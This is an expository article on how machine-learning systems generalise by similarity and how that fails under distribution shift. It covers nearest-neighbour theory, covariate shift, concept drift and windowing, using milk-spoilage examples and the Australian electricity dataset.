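# Generalising by similarity in machine learning, and how it fails when runtime differs from training in ways that are hard to see

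## What it means to generalise by similarity

In machine learning, developers fit a system to examples instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. Each training example pairs an input with an answer, and the system must then answer for inputs that were not among the examples. Generalisation means getting those new answers right. Most learning systems rely, in one form or another, on the assumption that similar inputs have the same answer. This assumption works well when runtime, the period of use, is like training. It can fail when the two differ, and the failure is hard to notice if the difference is not visible.

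David Hume examined this assumption in his 1748 essay *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, where he summed up all reasoning from experience: "From causes, which appear similar, we expect similar effects." Bread nourished us yesterday, so we expect a loaf of the same colour and consistency to nourish us today. Hume could find no argument that justifies this expectation. We see the loaf's colour but not what makes it nourishing, and the next loaf may be "only in appearance similar". He also noticed that we do not fully trust resemblance alone. Eggs look very alike, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same, and we become confident only after a long run of uniform cases.

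Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell concludes that the chicken needed a more refined view of what stays uniform in nature, rather than no expectations at all. The chapter *On Induction* illustrates this with the rule "unsupported bodies fall", which has exceptions in balloons and aeroplanes, whereas the laws of motion and gravitation explain both why a stone falls and why a balloon rises. A learner is in the chicken's position because many regularities fit its past, and it has to pick one that will continue to hold.

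### Why a learner needs a bias

A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it uses to choose among the many rules that fit its training data. Gordon and desJardins' survey of the subject traces the definition to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another beyond strict consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense is not a flaw, since a learner without it could not learn.

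The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible ways of assigning one of two answers to each input (reviewed in Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). A learner that does better than chance on some of these assignments must therefore do worse than chance on others.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the proof, which only requires counting, with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty, which leaves four possible combinations of answers. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one combination, about one kind in two combinations, and about neither in the last,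 so its average accuracy across the four combinations is one half. The six kinds already tasted don't help, because all four combinations fit them equally well.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in which intuition favours one answer more strongly. The example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and an unknown function that turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Asked what it turns 0 into, nearly everyone answers 0, guessing that the function leaves its input unchanged. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits the three observations, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and the same number of them give each of the nineteen possible answers for 0, so the preference for 0 comes from the person guessing.

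A bias's success on earlier problems does not by itself justify expecting it to work on the next. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies one level up. If each past problem is treated as a single training example, the past problems leave every possible next problem equally open. Hume had already called this kind of appeal to past success circular, and Russell wrote that we have experience of past futures but none of future ones. Testing on held-out data does not remove the circularity. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), researchers' preference for such tests must itself correspond to a bias about which problems will arise.

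The theorems are less troubling for people who build such systems than they first appear. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the average gives equal weight to every conceivable labelling, which comes close to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in several collections of images and tables, and the labels shrank far below the size that random labels would need. Real problems seem to share a good deal of simple structure, which a learner that prefers simple patterns can exploit on many of them. Even so, the learner still needs a bias. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) likewise argues that transformers, the network design behind current language models, do well across text, images and sound because their built-in preferences happen to suit those problems.

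### The smoothness condition

Trust in resemblance is one such bias, and it has a standard mathematical form. Suppose a household wants to predict whether a carton of milk is sour from the number of days it has been open. The condition is

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′)^α

Here x and x′ are two inputs, say a carton open for 4 days and one open for 6. η (eta) is the probability of an answer at a given input. For example, η(4), the chance that a carton open for 4 days is sour, might be 0.05, and η(6) might be 0.20. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference between these probabilities, here 0.15. The distance between the inputs, d(x, x′), is 2 days. L is a positive constant that limits how fast the probability may change. With L = 0.1 and α = 1, the probability may change by at most 0.2 over two days, so a change of 0.15 is within the limit.

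The exponent α, usually between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the allowed change in probability shrinks as two examples get closer. If the gap between them is a hundredth as wide, the allowed change is a hundredth as large when α = 1, but a tenth as large when α = ½. A smaller α therefore lets the probability change more steeply between near neighbours. Mathematicians call this condition Hölder continuity. It limits only the probability, so two cartons of the same age may still turn out differently.

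Chen and Shah (2018) open *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* with the sentence "Things that appear similar are likely similar", and much of their theory rests on this condition. They acknowledge that its parameters, L and α, are hard to estimate for a real dataset, so people who depend on the condition can seldom check it.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, argue that the change in η between two points should be compared with the share of inputs lying between them, rather than with the distance. Most cartons are empty within a week, so a household's notebook has many entries between day 3 and day 4 and hardly any between day 20 and day 25. A sharp rise in sourness does little harm where entries are dense, because close neighbours are always available, while a much gentler rise can mislead where entries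 are sparse. They also show that smoothness is not strictly necessary. If milk were always fine up to some hour and always sour after it, η would jump from 0 to 1 and no value of L would satisfy the smoothness condition, yet a learner that copies its nearest examples would go wrong only for cartons close to that hour.

### Which features count

A programmer has to choose the distance d used so far, or a network has to learn one in training. Either way, the result is a similarity measure, which determines how near or far apart the learner treats two inputs. Using a different measure can reverse a prediction.

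Suppose the household now records whether each carton is kept in the fridge door, which is warmer, or at the back. A new carton has been open for 6 days in the door. The notebook lists carton A, open for 6 days at the back and still fine, and carton B, open for 4 days in the door and sour. If only days count, A is the nearest neighbour, at distance 0 against B's 2, and the prediction is "fine". If a difference in location counts as much as three days, A moves to distance 3 and B stays at 2, so the same data give the prediction "sour". Chen and Shah note that practitioners often choose features and distance ad hoc, and that a poor choice can make prediction impossible.

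The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this difficulty was fundamental. He objected that calling two things similar conveys nothing until we say in which respects, and that the importance of each respect varies with context and interest. In 1969, the physicist Satosi Watanabe turned a version of this objection into the "ugly duckling theorem", which Sterkenburg and Grünwald list as a precursor of the no-free-lunch results. An example with three birds shows why the theorem has that name.

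We can call two swans more alike than a swan and a duckling only if we have already decided that some properties matter more than others. Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, can form eight groups: the empty one, A alone, B alone, C alone, A with B, A with C, B with C, and all three. We can treat each group as a property that its members share, and give no group priority. Four of the groups include both swans or neither: the empty group, C alone, A with B, and all three. Four also include both swan A and the duckling or neither: the empty group, B alone, A with C, and all three. The count for swan B and the duckling is four again. By this measure, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other, and the same result holds for any number of objects.

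Goodman's most famous example adds time. Corfield retells it in *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter on learning systems whose test data differ from their training data. Something is "grue" if it is first observed before some future date and is green, or if it is not first observed before then and is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports two incompatible predictions about emeralds first observed after that date.

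Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", just as we do to define "grue". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about modern networks, where choosing the language in which a model counts as simple is part of the bias. Goodman's own answer was that past use has established "green" in our vocabulary. Corfield gives more weight to background knowledge, since nothing in mineralogy or optics would let the date of first observation affect an emerald's colour. Background knowledge can also count against generalising with an ordinary word. All the leaves someone inspects from May to July may be green, but nobody expects this to hold in November.

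A learner also can't avoid the risk by counting every difference between inputs. Corfield imagines tagging each input as training or testing and using a measure that places differently tagged inputs far apart. This measure would always register the change from training to testing, but a learner using it couldn't generalise, because no training example would be near any test input. Any usable measure has to ignore most properties of its inputs, and some of those it ignores may matter.

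### Shift and noise

An environment is stationary if the probability distribution of inputs and correct answers stays the same over time. For example, if a family always buys milk from the same dairy, keeps its fridge at a steady temperature and drinks the milk at a steady pace, next month's cartons will be much like last month's in age and sourness. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

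In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, when the children leave home, a carton of milk lasts ten days instead of four. Ten-day-old milk is as likely to be sour as it always was, but the notebook has no entries for milk that old.

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that produces the data. The harmful kind changes the right answer for a given input. For example, if a dairy starts heating its milk less, a carton that has been open for five days, which used to be fine, will now often be sour.

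Label noise means training answers that are wrong or random. For example, the person who tastes the milk has a cold some mornings and labels a sour carton "fine".

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends on what the learner records. If the notebook had a column for the dairy's heating process, weakly heated milk would be a new kind of input whose right answer had never changed, so the change would be covariate shift. Corfield goes further, arguing that all learning faces covariate shift if time and place are among the inputs. If Russell's chicken records only the man and his arrival, the link between input and outcome changed overnight. If it also records its own weight, the link between weight and slaughter may have been the same all along, with the chicken heavier on the last morning than on any before.

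### Resemblance and rule

A system answers by resemblance when it compares a new input with examples it has stored or learned from, and returns the answer that goes with the closest ones. It answers by a rule when it applies a procedure whose steps do not depend on how familiar the input looks. Long division, for example, works on numbers that nobody has divided before. A system's design does not determine which of the two it does. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of data, can give neural networks rule-like behaviour that researchers used to think required explicit symbols.

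### Four conditions

Answering by resemblance works reliably when four conditions hold together:

1. The similarity measure tracks what decides the answer.
2. The link between input and answer holds still, or moves more slowly than fresh data arrive.
3. Runtime inputs lie close to training examples.
4. Noise is unrelated to what matters, so that averaging removes it.

A measure can break the first condition and still score well in training. Suppose the household's milk sours because of warmth rather than age, but during training the oldest cartons always stood in the door, where it is warmer. A measure that compares cartons by age then predicts sourness very well, even though it ignores the shelf. The notebook won't show the flaw until somebody puts a fresh carton in the door.

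The second condition allows change, as long as the updates are fast enough to keep up with it. If a dairy alters its process a little each season, a household that tastes every carton and drops last year's entries from its notebook will not be misled. If the dairy made the same total change overnight, that household would make mistakes for a while. A household that filled its notebook once and never updated it would go wrong in either case.

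When the third condition fails, a system may show no sign of it. Chen and Shah describe training examples bunched around an average and a new input far out to one side. A method that always uses a fixed number of nearest examples will take them from the distant bunch and return an answer in the usual form. A method that uses only examples within a fixed radius will find none, which a programmer can at least test for. The fourth condition is in tension with the third, because averaging over more examples cancels more noise but means including examples that are further away.

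The kind of noise matters more than the amount, because averaging tends to cancel random errors but not errors that all go the same way. Suppose 30% of cartons open for five days are actually sour, and the taster gets one carton in ten wrong, at random. On average the notebook will show 34% as sour (27 of the 30 sour cartons in every hundred, plus 7 of the 70 good ones). That is slightly too high but still on the correct side of one half, and more cartons make the figure steadier. If instead the taster dislikes one brand and writes "sour" beside every carton of it, the notebook will show 100% for that brand, and each new carton will make the wrong answer look better supported.

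A difference between training and runtime is hard to see when it changes the right answer but neither the learner's measure of similarity nor its overseers' checks detect it. If the measure leaves out the warm door but someone tastes a carton from it every week, the household finds the mistakes within days. If the household checks its predictions only against old pages of the notebook, the check has the same gap as the measure. If the dairy then changes its process but not the carton, the milk can be sour after a number of days that used to leave it fresh, even though the predictions still agree with every old page.

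## The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule uses little more than the assumption that similar inputs have the same answer. A program stores every training example. When a new input arrives, the program measures its distance to each stored input and returns the answer of the closest one. There is no fitting stage, and the programmer chooses only the distance measure. In a common variant, k-nearest-neighbour voting, the program returns the most common answer among the k closest examples. The rule is simple enough for mathematicians to work out how often it errs, so it is useful for showing what each of the four conditions contributes.

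The rule goes back to *Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1951), a report that two Berkeley statisticians wrote for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine. They considered how to decide which of two populations a new observation came from, given samples from both. The usual method assumed that both populations followed bell curves of the same shape. Fix and Hodges warned that this method could give very bad results when the assumption was false, and they looked for one that assumed no particular shape.

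Their first idea was to draw a small region around the new observation and count the sample points from each population inside it. But a very small region holds too few points for a reliable count, and a large one mostly reflects points some distance from the observation. So they suggested choosing a number k, widening the region until it holds k points from the two samples combined, and comparing the counts. They proved that this procedure comes to agree with the best possible one as the samples grow, provided that k also grows without limit but its share of the total shrinks to zero.

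The proof needs the populations' densities to be continuous at the new observation. Without some such assumption, a density could be changed to any value at that single point without affecting the samples. Fix and Hodges also noted that results about ever larger samples do not show how well a procedure works on samples of ordinary size, and their second report, *Discriminatory Analysis* (1952), dealt with small samples.

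### The Cover and Hart bound

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied what happens when the program copies a single neighbour. They compared the rule with the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any rule could reach, given the randomness in the answers. If a tenth of all cartons open for five days are sour, and nothing in the notebook distinguishes them from the rest, even a perfect forecaster will be wrong about a tenth of them. Write R* for the Bayes error and R for the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule with unlimited examples. Then

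R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

so the rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule.

To prove this, suppose a new carton has been open for five days and has a 10% chance of being sour. With an unlimited notebook, the closest entry is for a carton of almost exactly the same age. If the chance of sourness changes smoothly with age, that carton also had a 10% chance of being sour. The two outcomes are independent, and the prediction is wrong when exactly one carton is sour, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

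At any input where the chance of "sour" is η, the same argument gives the nearest-neighbour rule an error probability of 2η(1 − η). The best forecaster always names the more likely answer there, so it errs with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η. The nearest-neighbour rule's error probability is therefore 2r(1 − r), which is at least r because r is at most one half. This gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from averaging over all inputs. The average of 2r(1 − r) equals 2R*(1 − R*) minus twice the variance of r, so it is at most 2R*(1 − R*), because a variance can't be negative.

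The variance term means the rule does worst when the noise is the same everywhere. Suppose instead that 80% of inputs have certain answers and the other 20% are coin flips. The Bayes error is still 10%, but the nearest-neighbour rule now matches it, because it makes no mistakes on the 80% and no rule can do better than chance on the coin flips.

Cover later remarked in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1982) that, in a sense, the nearest neighbour holds half of the classification information in an infinite sample. When noise is low, the rule's error can be nearly double the Bayes error, so a Bayes error of 1% can become 1.98%. When noise is high, copying the neighbour's label raises the error by a smaller factor, and a Bayes error of 40% becomes at most 48%.

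The argument uses three assumptions. The notebook must be unlimited, so that the closest entry is as close as we like. The probability η must be smooth, so that a close entry has nearly the same odds. And the new carton must come from the same distribution as the old ones, because otherwise the notebook might never contain entries close to it.

Later work showed that the second assumption is unnecessary, at least in the limit of unlimited examples. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved that the bound holds for every distribution of inputs and answers, a result he traced to earlier work by the statistician Charles Stone. With enough stored examples, the rule eventually resolves almost any pattern, however jagged, but without smoothness there is no general guarantee about how many examples that takes.

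Devroye also considered the extreme case in which all inputs are identical. Suppose that every carton has been open for exactly five days and that the program breaks ties by taking the earliest entry. The program then answers every question with that entry's label. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, nine households in ten will have an error rate of 10% and the tenth will have an error rate of 90%. The average is 18%, as the theorem requires, although no household has that error rate. Stone's remedy is to take a vote among all the tied entries.

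### What voting gains and loses

Suppose the household's taster mislabels one carton in ten at random, both when filling the notebook and when checking predictions, and that the answer is otherwise always clear. The Bayes error is 10%. Copying one neighbour gives an error of 18%, as before. With three neighbours, the vote is wrong only if at least two of the three labels are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The prediction therefore disagrees with the taster 0.972 × 0.1 + 0.028 × 0.9 = 12.2% of the time. With five neighbours, the probability of a wrong vote is about 0.0086, and the error falls to 10.7%.

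Most of the remaining measured error comes from the taster's mistakes during checking. Measured against the true state of the milk, the three error rates are 10%, 2.8% and 0.9%. Voting can therefore give very accurate answers from a fairly inaccurate notebook, as long as the mistakes are independent. If the taster's colds last for weeks, so that neighbouring entries tend to be wrong together, five votes may be little better than one. In the worst case, where all five neighbours are right or wrong together, the measured error stays at 18%.

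Voting can also give the wrong prediction for true exceptions. Suppose the fridge has a chiller drawer, just above freezing, in which milk keeps for weeks. The notebook records which cartons were kept in the drawer, and the distance takes this into account. It has only two entries from the drawer so far, both for cartons that were still fine after twelve days, while every other carton of about that age was sour. A new carton has now been in the drawer for twelve days. Its two nearest neighbours are the cartons from the drawer, and the next three are sour cartons from ordinary shelves. The prediction is "fine" with k = 1 or k = 3, but "sour" with k = 5, by three votes to two.

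The vote goes wrong in this example because there are too few entries from the drawer, not because of a fault in the data or the distance. A third entry would change the result. But a program that counts labels cannot distinguish two true exceptions from two mistakes, so any k large enough to suppress pairs of mistakes will also suppress pairs of exceptions. A related conflict arises when deep networks memorise rare examples.

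### Deleting examples that disagree

Another way to deal with noise is to clean the stored examples before using them. Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, proposed a procedure for problems such as reading handwriting and decoding hand-sent Morse code. It compares each stored example's answer with the majority answer among its K nearest neighbours. After checking every example, it deletes those that disagree with the majority of their neighbours. It then classifies each new input by copying the answer of the single nearest example that remains.

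Wilson derived a formula for the result with unlimited data, which the 10% taster and K = 3 can illustrate. Out of 10,000 entries, 1,000 are wrong. Three random neighbours outvote a wrong entry 97.2% of the time, so editing removes 972 of them. It also removes 2.8% of the 9,000 correct entries, or 252. The edited notebook has 8,776 entries, of which 28 are wrong. Copying the nearest remaining entry gives an error of 10.3%, compared with 12.2% for a plain vote among three.

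In Wilson's calculations, the error after editing with three neighbours is never more than about 15% above the Bayes error, whatever the noise level. With twenty neighbours the worst case is still about 7% above it, so he doubted the extra work was worthwhile. For one problem with a Bayes error of around 1%, he estimated that an observer would need about 100,000 decisions to tell reliably whether they came from the edited rule or the best possible one.

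Editing handles exceptions worse than voting does. With K = 3, each of the two cartons from the chiller drawer has the other as its nearest neighbour, followed by two sour cartons from the shelves. Each is therefore outvoted two to one, and editing deletes both. A plain vote among three would have classified a new carton in the drawer correctly, because the new carton would have both stored drawer cartons as neighbours, whereas each of those has only the other. After editing, the rule predicts "sour" for the drawer, and the notebook no longer contains any counterexamples.

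Wilson's theorem holds, but it assumes unlimited data and densities that are continuous around the new input. Under those assumptions, the drawer would have plenty of entries. In a finite notebook, a rare case may look exactly like a mistake, so editing can remove it. Testing the edited rule on the edited notebook will not reveal the problem, because the drawer's test cases have been removed too.

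### Noise against blur

A larger k reduces noise but brings in more distant neighbours, and Chaudhuri and Dasgupta put the two effects on the same scale. The noise is the error in the average of k random labels, which is typically about 1/√k. The k neighbours of an input occupy a region that contains about k/n of all inputs, where n is the number of stored examples. If the inputs are spread fairly evenly over d dimensions, the width of this region is proportional to (k/n)^(1/d). By the smoothness condition, the blur, which is how much η can change across the region, is then roughly L(k/n)^(α/d).

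In one dimension, with L = α = 1 and a notebook of 1,000 entries, raising k from 10 to 500 reduces the noise from about 0.32 to about 0.04 but increases the blur from 0.01 to 0.5. The two balance at k = 100, where each is 0.1. In general, the best k is proportional to n^(2α/(2α + d)), which satisfies Fix and Hodges' requirement that k grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Forecasters who average over recent days face the same trade-off when choosing how many days to include.

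With k chosen in this way, the excess error, meaning the error above the Bayes error, shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−α(β + 1)/(2α + d))

apart from a constant factor. The new symbol β describes how rare close calls are: the share of inputs whose η lies within t of one half is at most a constant times t^β. A large β speeds up learning, because a rough estimate of η is good enough to pick the likelier answer when η is far from one half. If there are no close calls at all, the excess error falls exponentially with n. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta point out that the rate matches the best that any method can achieve under similar assumptions, so a cleverer algorithm would not remove the dependence on d.

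### Why many dimensions leave neighbourhoods empty

The d in the exponent is called the curse of dimensionality. Suppose inputs are spread evenly and a program needs a neighbourhood that holds 1% of them. On a line of length 1, an interval of length 0.01 is enough. In a unit square, the neighbourhood must have sides of 0.1, and in a ten-dimensional unit cube, it must have sides of 0.63, because 0.63 to the tenth power is about 0.01. That neighbourhood covers well over half the range of every feature, so examples from it may have little in common with the new input. With sides of 0.1 instead, the program would need ten billion examples to have an average of one per neighbourhood.

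Even with the best k, noise and blur therefore both grow with the dimension. With a million examples and L = α = 1, the best k in one dimension is 10,000, and noise and blur are both about 0.01. In ten dimensions the best k is only 10, and both are about 0.32, so the rule can settle only the clearest cases. If β is also 1, halving the excess error takes about 2.8 times as much data in one dimension and 64 times as much in ten.

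The problem is often less severe with real data, because the features do not vary independently. Thousand-pixel pictures of a cup on a turntable have a thousand features each, but they differ only in the angle of the cup, so in effect they lie along a one-dimensional curve. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, proves for a related method that the rate depends on this smaller, intrinsic dimension, even if the user does not know it. This partly explains why copying neighbours can work on data with many features. It also means that having many examples close together helps only along the curve. A picture of the cup lying on its side may be far from every stored picture, however many there are.

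### When runtime inputs come from elsewhere

In all of the results so far, new inputs come from the same distribution as the stored examples. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, drop this assumption but keep the right answer for each input fixed, so their subject is covariate shift. Call the distribution of training inputs P and that of runtime inputs Q. What matters is whether training examples are available near the inputs that turn up at runtime, and their transfer exponent γ (gamma) measures this. It is the smallest number for which

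P(B(x, r)) ≥ C·Q(B(x, r))·(r/Δ)^γ

holds for essentially every runtime input x and every radius r. Here B(x, r) is the set of inputs within distance r of x, Δ is the largest possible distance between two inputs, and C is a positive constant no greater than 1. The left side is the chance that a training example falls near x, and Q(B(x, r)) is the chance that a runtime input does. The exponent limits how quickly training examples may thin out, relative to runtime inputs, as the neighbourhood shrinks.

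Suppose a fridge has a dial that runs from −1 to 1. While the household was filling its notebook, it seldom set the dial near the middle, with the density of entries proportional to the square of the distance from 0. A lodger then moves in and sets the dial uniformly at random. Settings within 0.1 of the middle account for 10% of runtime cartons but only 0.1% of the notebook's entries, a hundredfold shortage. Within 0.01, the shortage is ten-thousandfold. The shortage grows as the inverse square of the radius, so γ = 2. If the density of entries had never fallen below some fixed fraction of the runtime density, γ would be 0.

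The exponent γ can change when the training and runtime distributions are swapped. If the notebook covers all ages and all dial settings, and at runtime the dial never moves, then γ = 1, the difference between two dimensions and one. If the notebook covers a single setting and runtime covers all of them, γ is infinite. Many older measures of the difference between two distributions are symmetric, so they give the same value in both cases. Kpotufe and Martinet show that such measures can be large enough to suggest that the old data are useless even when a program can learn a good deal from them.

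Let n_P be the number of training examples and n_Q the number of labelled examples from runtime. For runtime inputs that are spread fairly evenly, the excess error is of the order

(n_P^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/α)) + n_Q)^(−(β + 1)/d₀), where d₀ = 2 + d/α

The first term in the large bracket is roughly the number of runtime examples that would be as useful as the training set. For the fridge dial, take d = α = β = 1, so that d₀ = 3. With γ = 0, 100,000 old entries are as useful as 100,000 new ones, and the rate is the same as without any shift. With γ = 2, the exponent on n_P is 3/5, so 100,000 old entries are only as useful as about 1,000 new ones, leaving constants aside. In the second case, the household would gain more from tasting a few thousand of the lodger's cartons than from doubling the number of old entries in its notebook.

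Voting among the k nearest neighbours achieves this rate for a suitable k. Kpotufe and Martinet also prove that no classifier can improve on it in the worst case, even one designed with full knowledge of P and Q. Unlabelled runtime inputs therefore do not improve the rate, but they can help in choosing which inputs to label. Kpotufe and Martinet extend a scheme that requests labels only where old examples are scarce. A new input needs no label if at least k of its 2k nearest neighbours, among both old and new inputs, are already labelled.

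### Where training data are absent

When some runtime inputs have no training examples near them, γ is infinite, the exponent on n_P falls to 0, and the old data are worth about one new example, however many there are. In this worst-case analysis, γ is infinite whether the gap affects 1% of runtime inputs or all of them. Kpotufe and Martinet's extension to such cases adds a separate error term for the inputs in the gap.

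The vote can even be more one-sided than usual. For the family whose cartons began to last ten days instead of four, the five nearest neighbours of a ten-day-old carton are all four-day-old cartons. Nearly all of those were fine, so the vote for "fine" will often be unanimous. Adding more four-day-old cartons makes the prediction more stable but no more accurate. The Cover and Hart argument fails at its first step here, because the nearest neighbour never gets closer than six days.

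The transfer exponent relies on a largest distance Δ, but many quantities, such as incomes or waiting times, have no natural maximum. Zamolodtchikov (2026) points out in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* that the exponent becomes infinite whenever inputs are unbounded, even when learning is possible. His replacement, the transfer function, is the average of p(X)^(−γ) over runtime inputs X, where p is the density of training inputs. It is large when runtime inputs often fall where training examples are sparse. The largest γ for which the average stays finite, written γ*, determines how fast a program can learn. A higher γ* is better, unlike a higher transfer exponent.

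Suppose carton ages follow an exponential distribution, in which older cartons are steadily rarer but no age is impossible. If the average age is 2 days in the notebook and 4 days at runtime, then γ* = 2/4 = ½. With no labelled runtime examples, the squared error in estimating η shrinks roughly as n to the power −γ* or −2α/(2α + d), whichever is slower. For α = d = 1 the second exponent is −⅔, so raising the average runtime age from 2 days to 3 barely slows learning. At 4 days, halving the error takes 4 times as much data instead of 2.8 times, and at 8 days it takes 16 times as much. A long tail of unfamiliar inputs slows learning gradually, unlike a complete gap.

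Zamolodtchikov reaches these rates with a nearest-neighbour method that chooses a different k at each location and requires no information about how P and Q differ. In some cases, combining old and new examples works better than using either set alone. The theory requires that the density of inputs not change too abruptly from one place to the next, which rules out even the normal distribution.

Viel's result covers bell curves, but it concerns averages rather than individual predictions. One such average is the share of a program's predictions that will be wrong on unlabelled runtime inputs. To estimate it, the method finds the labelled example closest to each runtime input, checks whether the program was wrong about that example, and averages the results. One neighbour is enough, because averaging over many runtime inputs cancels the noise and a larger k would only blur the estimate. For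 exponentially distributed ages, a fast rate is guaranteed as long as the average age at runtime is less than twice the average age in training. Viel proves that beyond that point the achievable rate can be slower for every method, no matter how smooth the underlying function is.

Viel's method also discards neighbours beyond a fixed radius, on the grounds that distant examples carry no relevant information about a general smooth function. With such a limit, a household would notice at once that the ten-day-old cartons were too far from its recorded examples. If its notebook records only age, it would not notice any difference in fresh cartons kept in the warm door.

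## Electricity prices and other slowly changing data

Most nearest-neighbour theory assumes that the process generating the data is stationary. Many real datasets are collected over time from a process that keeps changing, and a simple way to handle this is to treat recent cases as the similar ones. Researchers have tested this approach most often on Australian electricity prices.

The dataset's catalogue entry, *electricity* (Harries, Gama and Bifet, 2014), describes 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, dated from 7 May 1996 to 5 December 1998. Each record gives the date, the day of the week, the time of day, the price and demand in New South Wales and in neighbouring Victoria, and the scheduled transfer of electricity between the two states. The task is to predict whether the New South Wales price is above (UP) or below (DOWN) its average over the last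 24 hours. About 58% of the records are labelled DOWN.

The market changed during those two and a half years. According to Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, prices varied with the season and the weather, and the market expanded into adjacent regions. One region could then sell its surplus to the next, which damped the extreme prices. These changes make concept drift likely, but the records don't mark when it happens, and Gama and colleagues write that they do not know when drift occurs "or if there is drift". *AIBL* (2026), which tests a newer learner on the same records, gives no recovery times after drift because the dates of any drift are unknown.

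### Why recent cases are a good guide

Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found that a program can label about 85% of the half-hours correctly by repeating the last label, without using prices, demand or the time of day. If successive labels were independent, it would get only 51% right, the chance that two labels drawn at random agree (0.58² + 0.42²).

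The label therefore changes in only about 15% of half-hours and stays the same for a little over three hours on average. This is plausible because the label compares the price with a daily average, and demand stays high or low for hours at a time.

Repeating the last label amounts to the nearest-neighbour rule with time as the only feature. It works here because a new label arrives every half-hour and usually stays the same for several half-hours. The rule is wrong every time the label changes, and only then, so it never predicts a turn in the market.

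### Windows and forgetting

A program that uses more than one past case needs a rule for how far back to go. The usual method is a sliding window, which holds the latest w examples and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. A more gradual method gives every example a weight that shrinks with age. If the weight falls by 5% each half-hour, it halves about every seven hours.

Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat's FLORA programs, published in 1996, are among the best-known early systems for concept drift. FLORA2 added incoming examples to a window and deleted the oldest, as described in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020). It learned explicit rules from this window and adjusted the window's length according to how accurate the rules were and how many examples they covered. A later method, in *SVM detection of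 concept drift*, chooses the window length that gives the lowest estimated error on new examples.

### How long the window should be

Suppose a program estimates the current level of a price by averaging the last w observations. Each observation is the true level plus independent noise with variance σ², and the level drifts by δ (delta) per step, always in the same direction. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to σ²/w. But the observations are on average about w/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind the true level by about δw/2. Squaring the lag and adding the noise gives

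squared error ≈ σ²/w + δ²w²/4

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The error is lowest where the derivative, −σ²/w² + δ²w/2, equals zero, which gives

w ≈ (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the best window is about 27 steps. With δ = 0.1, it is about 6 steps, so drift ten times as fast shortens the best window by a factor of less than five. The trade-off between noise and blur is the same as in the nearest-neighbour rule, with age in place of distance.

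The formula requires the drift rate, which a forecaster seldom knows, and underestimating it increases the error more than overestimating it. If the drift is fast, using 27 steps instead of 6 raises the program's squared error from about 0.26 to about 1.86, roughly seven times as large. If the drift is slow, using 6 steps instead of 27 raises it from about 0.06 to about 0.17, roughly three times as large.

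A sudden jump is worse for the long window. Suppose the level has been steady and then rises by 2, twice the standard deviation of the noise. With a 27-step window, the estimate is still more than 1 too low after 13 steps and takes all 27 to catch up. In half-hourly data, catching up takes 13.5 hours, compared with 3 hours for a 6-step window. The outdated estimates also look reliable because averaging 27 observations cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.19, so they agree closely with one another even while they are wrong.

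Classification by majority vote behaves the same way. If the last 27 labels were all DOWN and every label from now on is UP, the program gives 14 wrong answers in a row, and the first few come from almost unanimous votes.

### How DDM and ADWIN tell change from noise

A drift detector is a program that tries to combine the benefits of long and short memory. The learner uses a long memory by default, and the detector shortens it when there is evidence that the data has changed. Detecting change is difficult because a few errors in a row may be due to chance.

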